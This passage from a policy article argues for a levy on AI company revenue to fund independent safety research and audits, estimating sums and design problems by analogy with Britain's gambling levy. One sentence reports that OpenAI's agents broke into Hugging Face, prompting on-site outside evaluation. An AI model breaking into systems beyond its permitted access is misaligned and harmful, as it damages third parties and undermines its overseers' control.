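The amounts would be large. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. In September Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Such figures are revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company will have earned less over the past twelve months.

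| Company | Approximate annualised revenue | 0.1% levy | 1% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $65 million | $650 million |
| OpenAI | $70 billion | $70 million | $700 million |
| Both | $135 billion | $135 million | $1.35 billion |

At 0.1%, the two companies would pay about as much in total as Coefficient's technical safety team gave out in 2025. At 1%, they would pay $1.35 billion a year, nearly ten times as much. Giving that away would take about 29 grant investigators if each handled as much money as Coefficient's did, which is roughly half to nearly all of the people thought to be doing this work. A government could start at 0.1% and raise the rate as it found people to spend the money well.

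A 1% levy would raise far less than the promised donations are worth, but it would be more reliable. Donors can change their minds, and revenue from customers rarely falls as fast as Anthropic's shares did after its listing. A levy would also let someone other than the companies and their staff choose the researchers, which was the main effect of Britain's levy on the country's largest gambling companies.

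A levy would be harder to design for AI than for gambling. OpenAI and Anthropic sell mostly AI, but Google and Meta also use it to improve search and advertising, and could argue for years about how much of their revenue should count. A levy on revenue would also charge companies that are losing money. A government could instead base the levy on how much companies spend on computing power, but then a company that became more efficient would pay less even if its models were just as dangerous.

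The government might also be a poor judge of how to spend the money. It may want AI companies to grow, just as the British Treasury wants the revenue from gambling duty. Berger also pointed out that the US and UK safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. An independent research council could choose the projects, while the government sets only the rate.

Public bodies already pay for a little of this work. Besides the grant from the UK's AI Security Institute, METR has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, though this provides only a small part of its income. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, possibly under national regulation. It also plans to commission an outside check, about once a year, on whether it has followed its own main procedures. A company that commissions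 its own auditor has some power over the auditor's future income, whereas levy money would let a regulator choose and pay the auditor.

Evaluators would still need access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's premises for six days at the company's invitation. An AI levy like Britain's gambling levy wouldn't by itself make companies open their records to outsiders. A law could require that, and Anthropic's policy offers a starting point. For a full external review, the policy requires Anthropic to give reviewers its risk report within a week of giving it to the board, omitting only what it must for legal reasons, and to ask them to comment publicly within 30 days.
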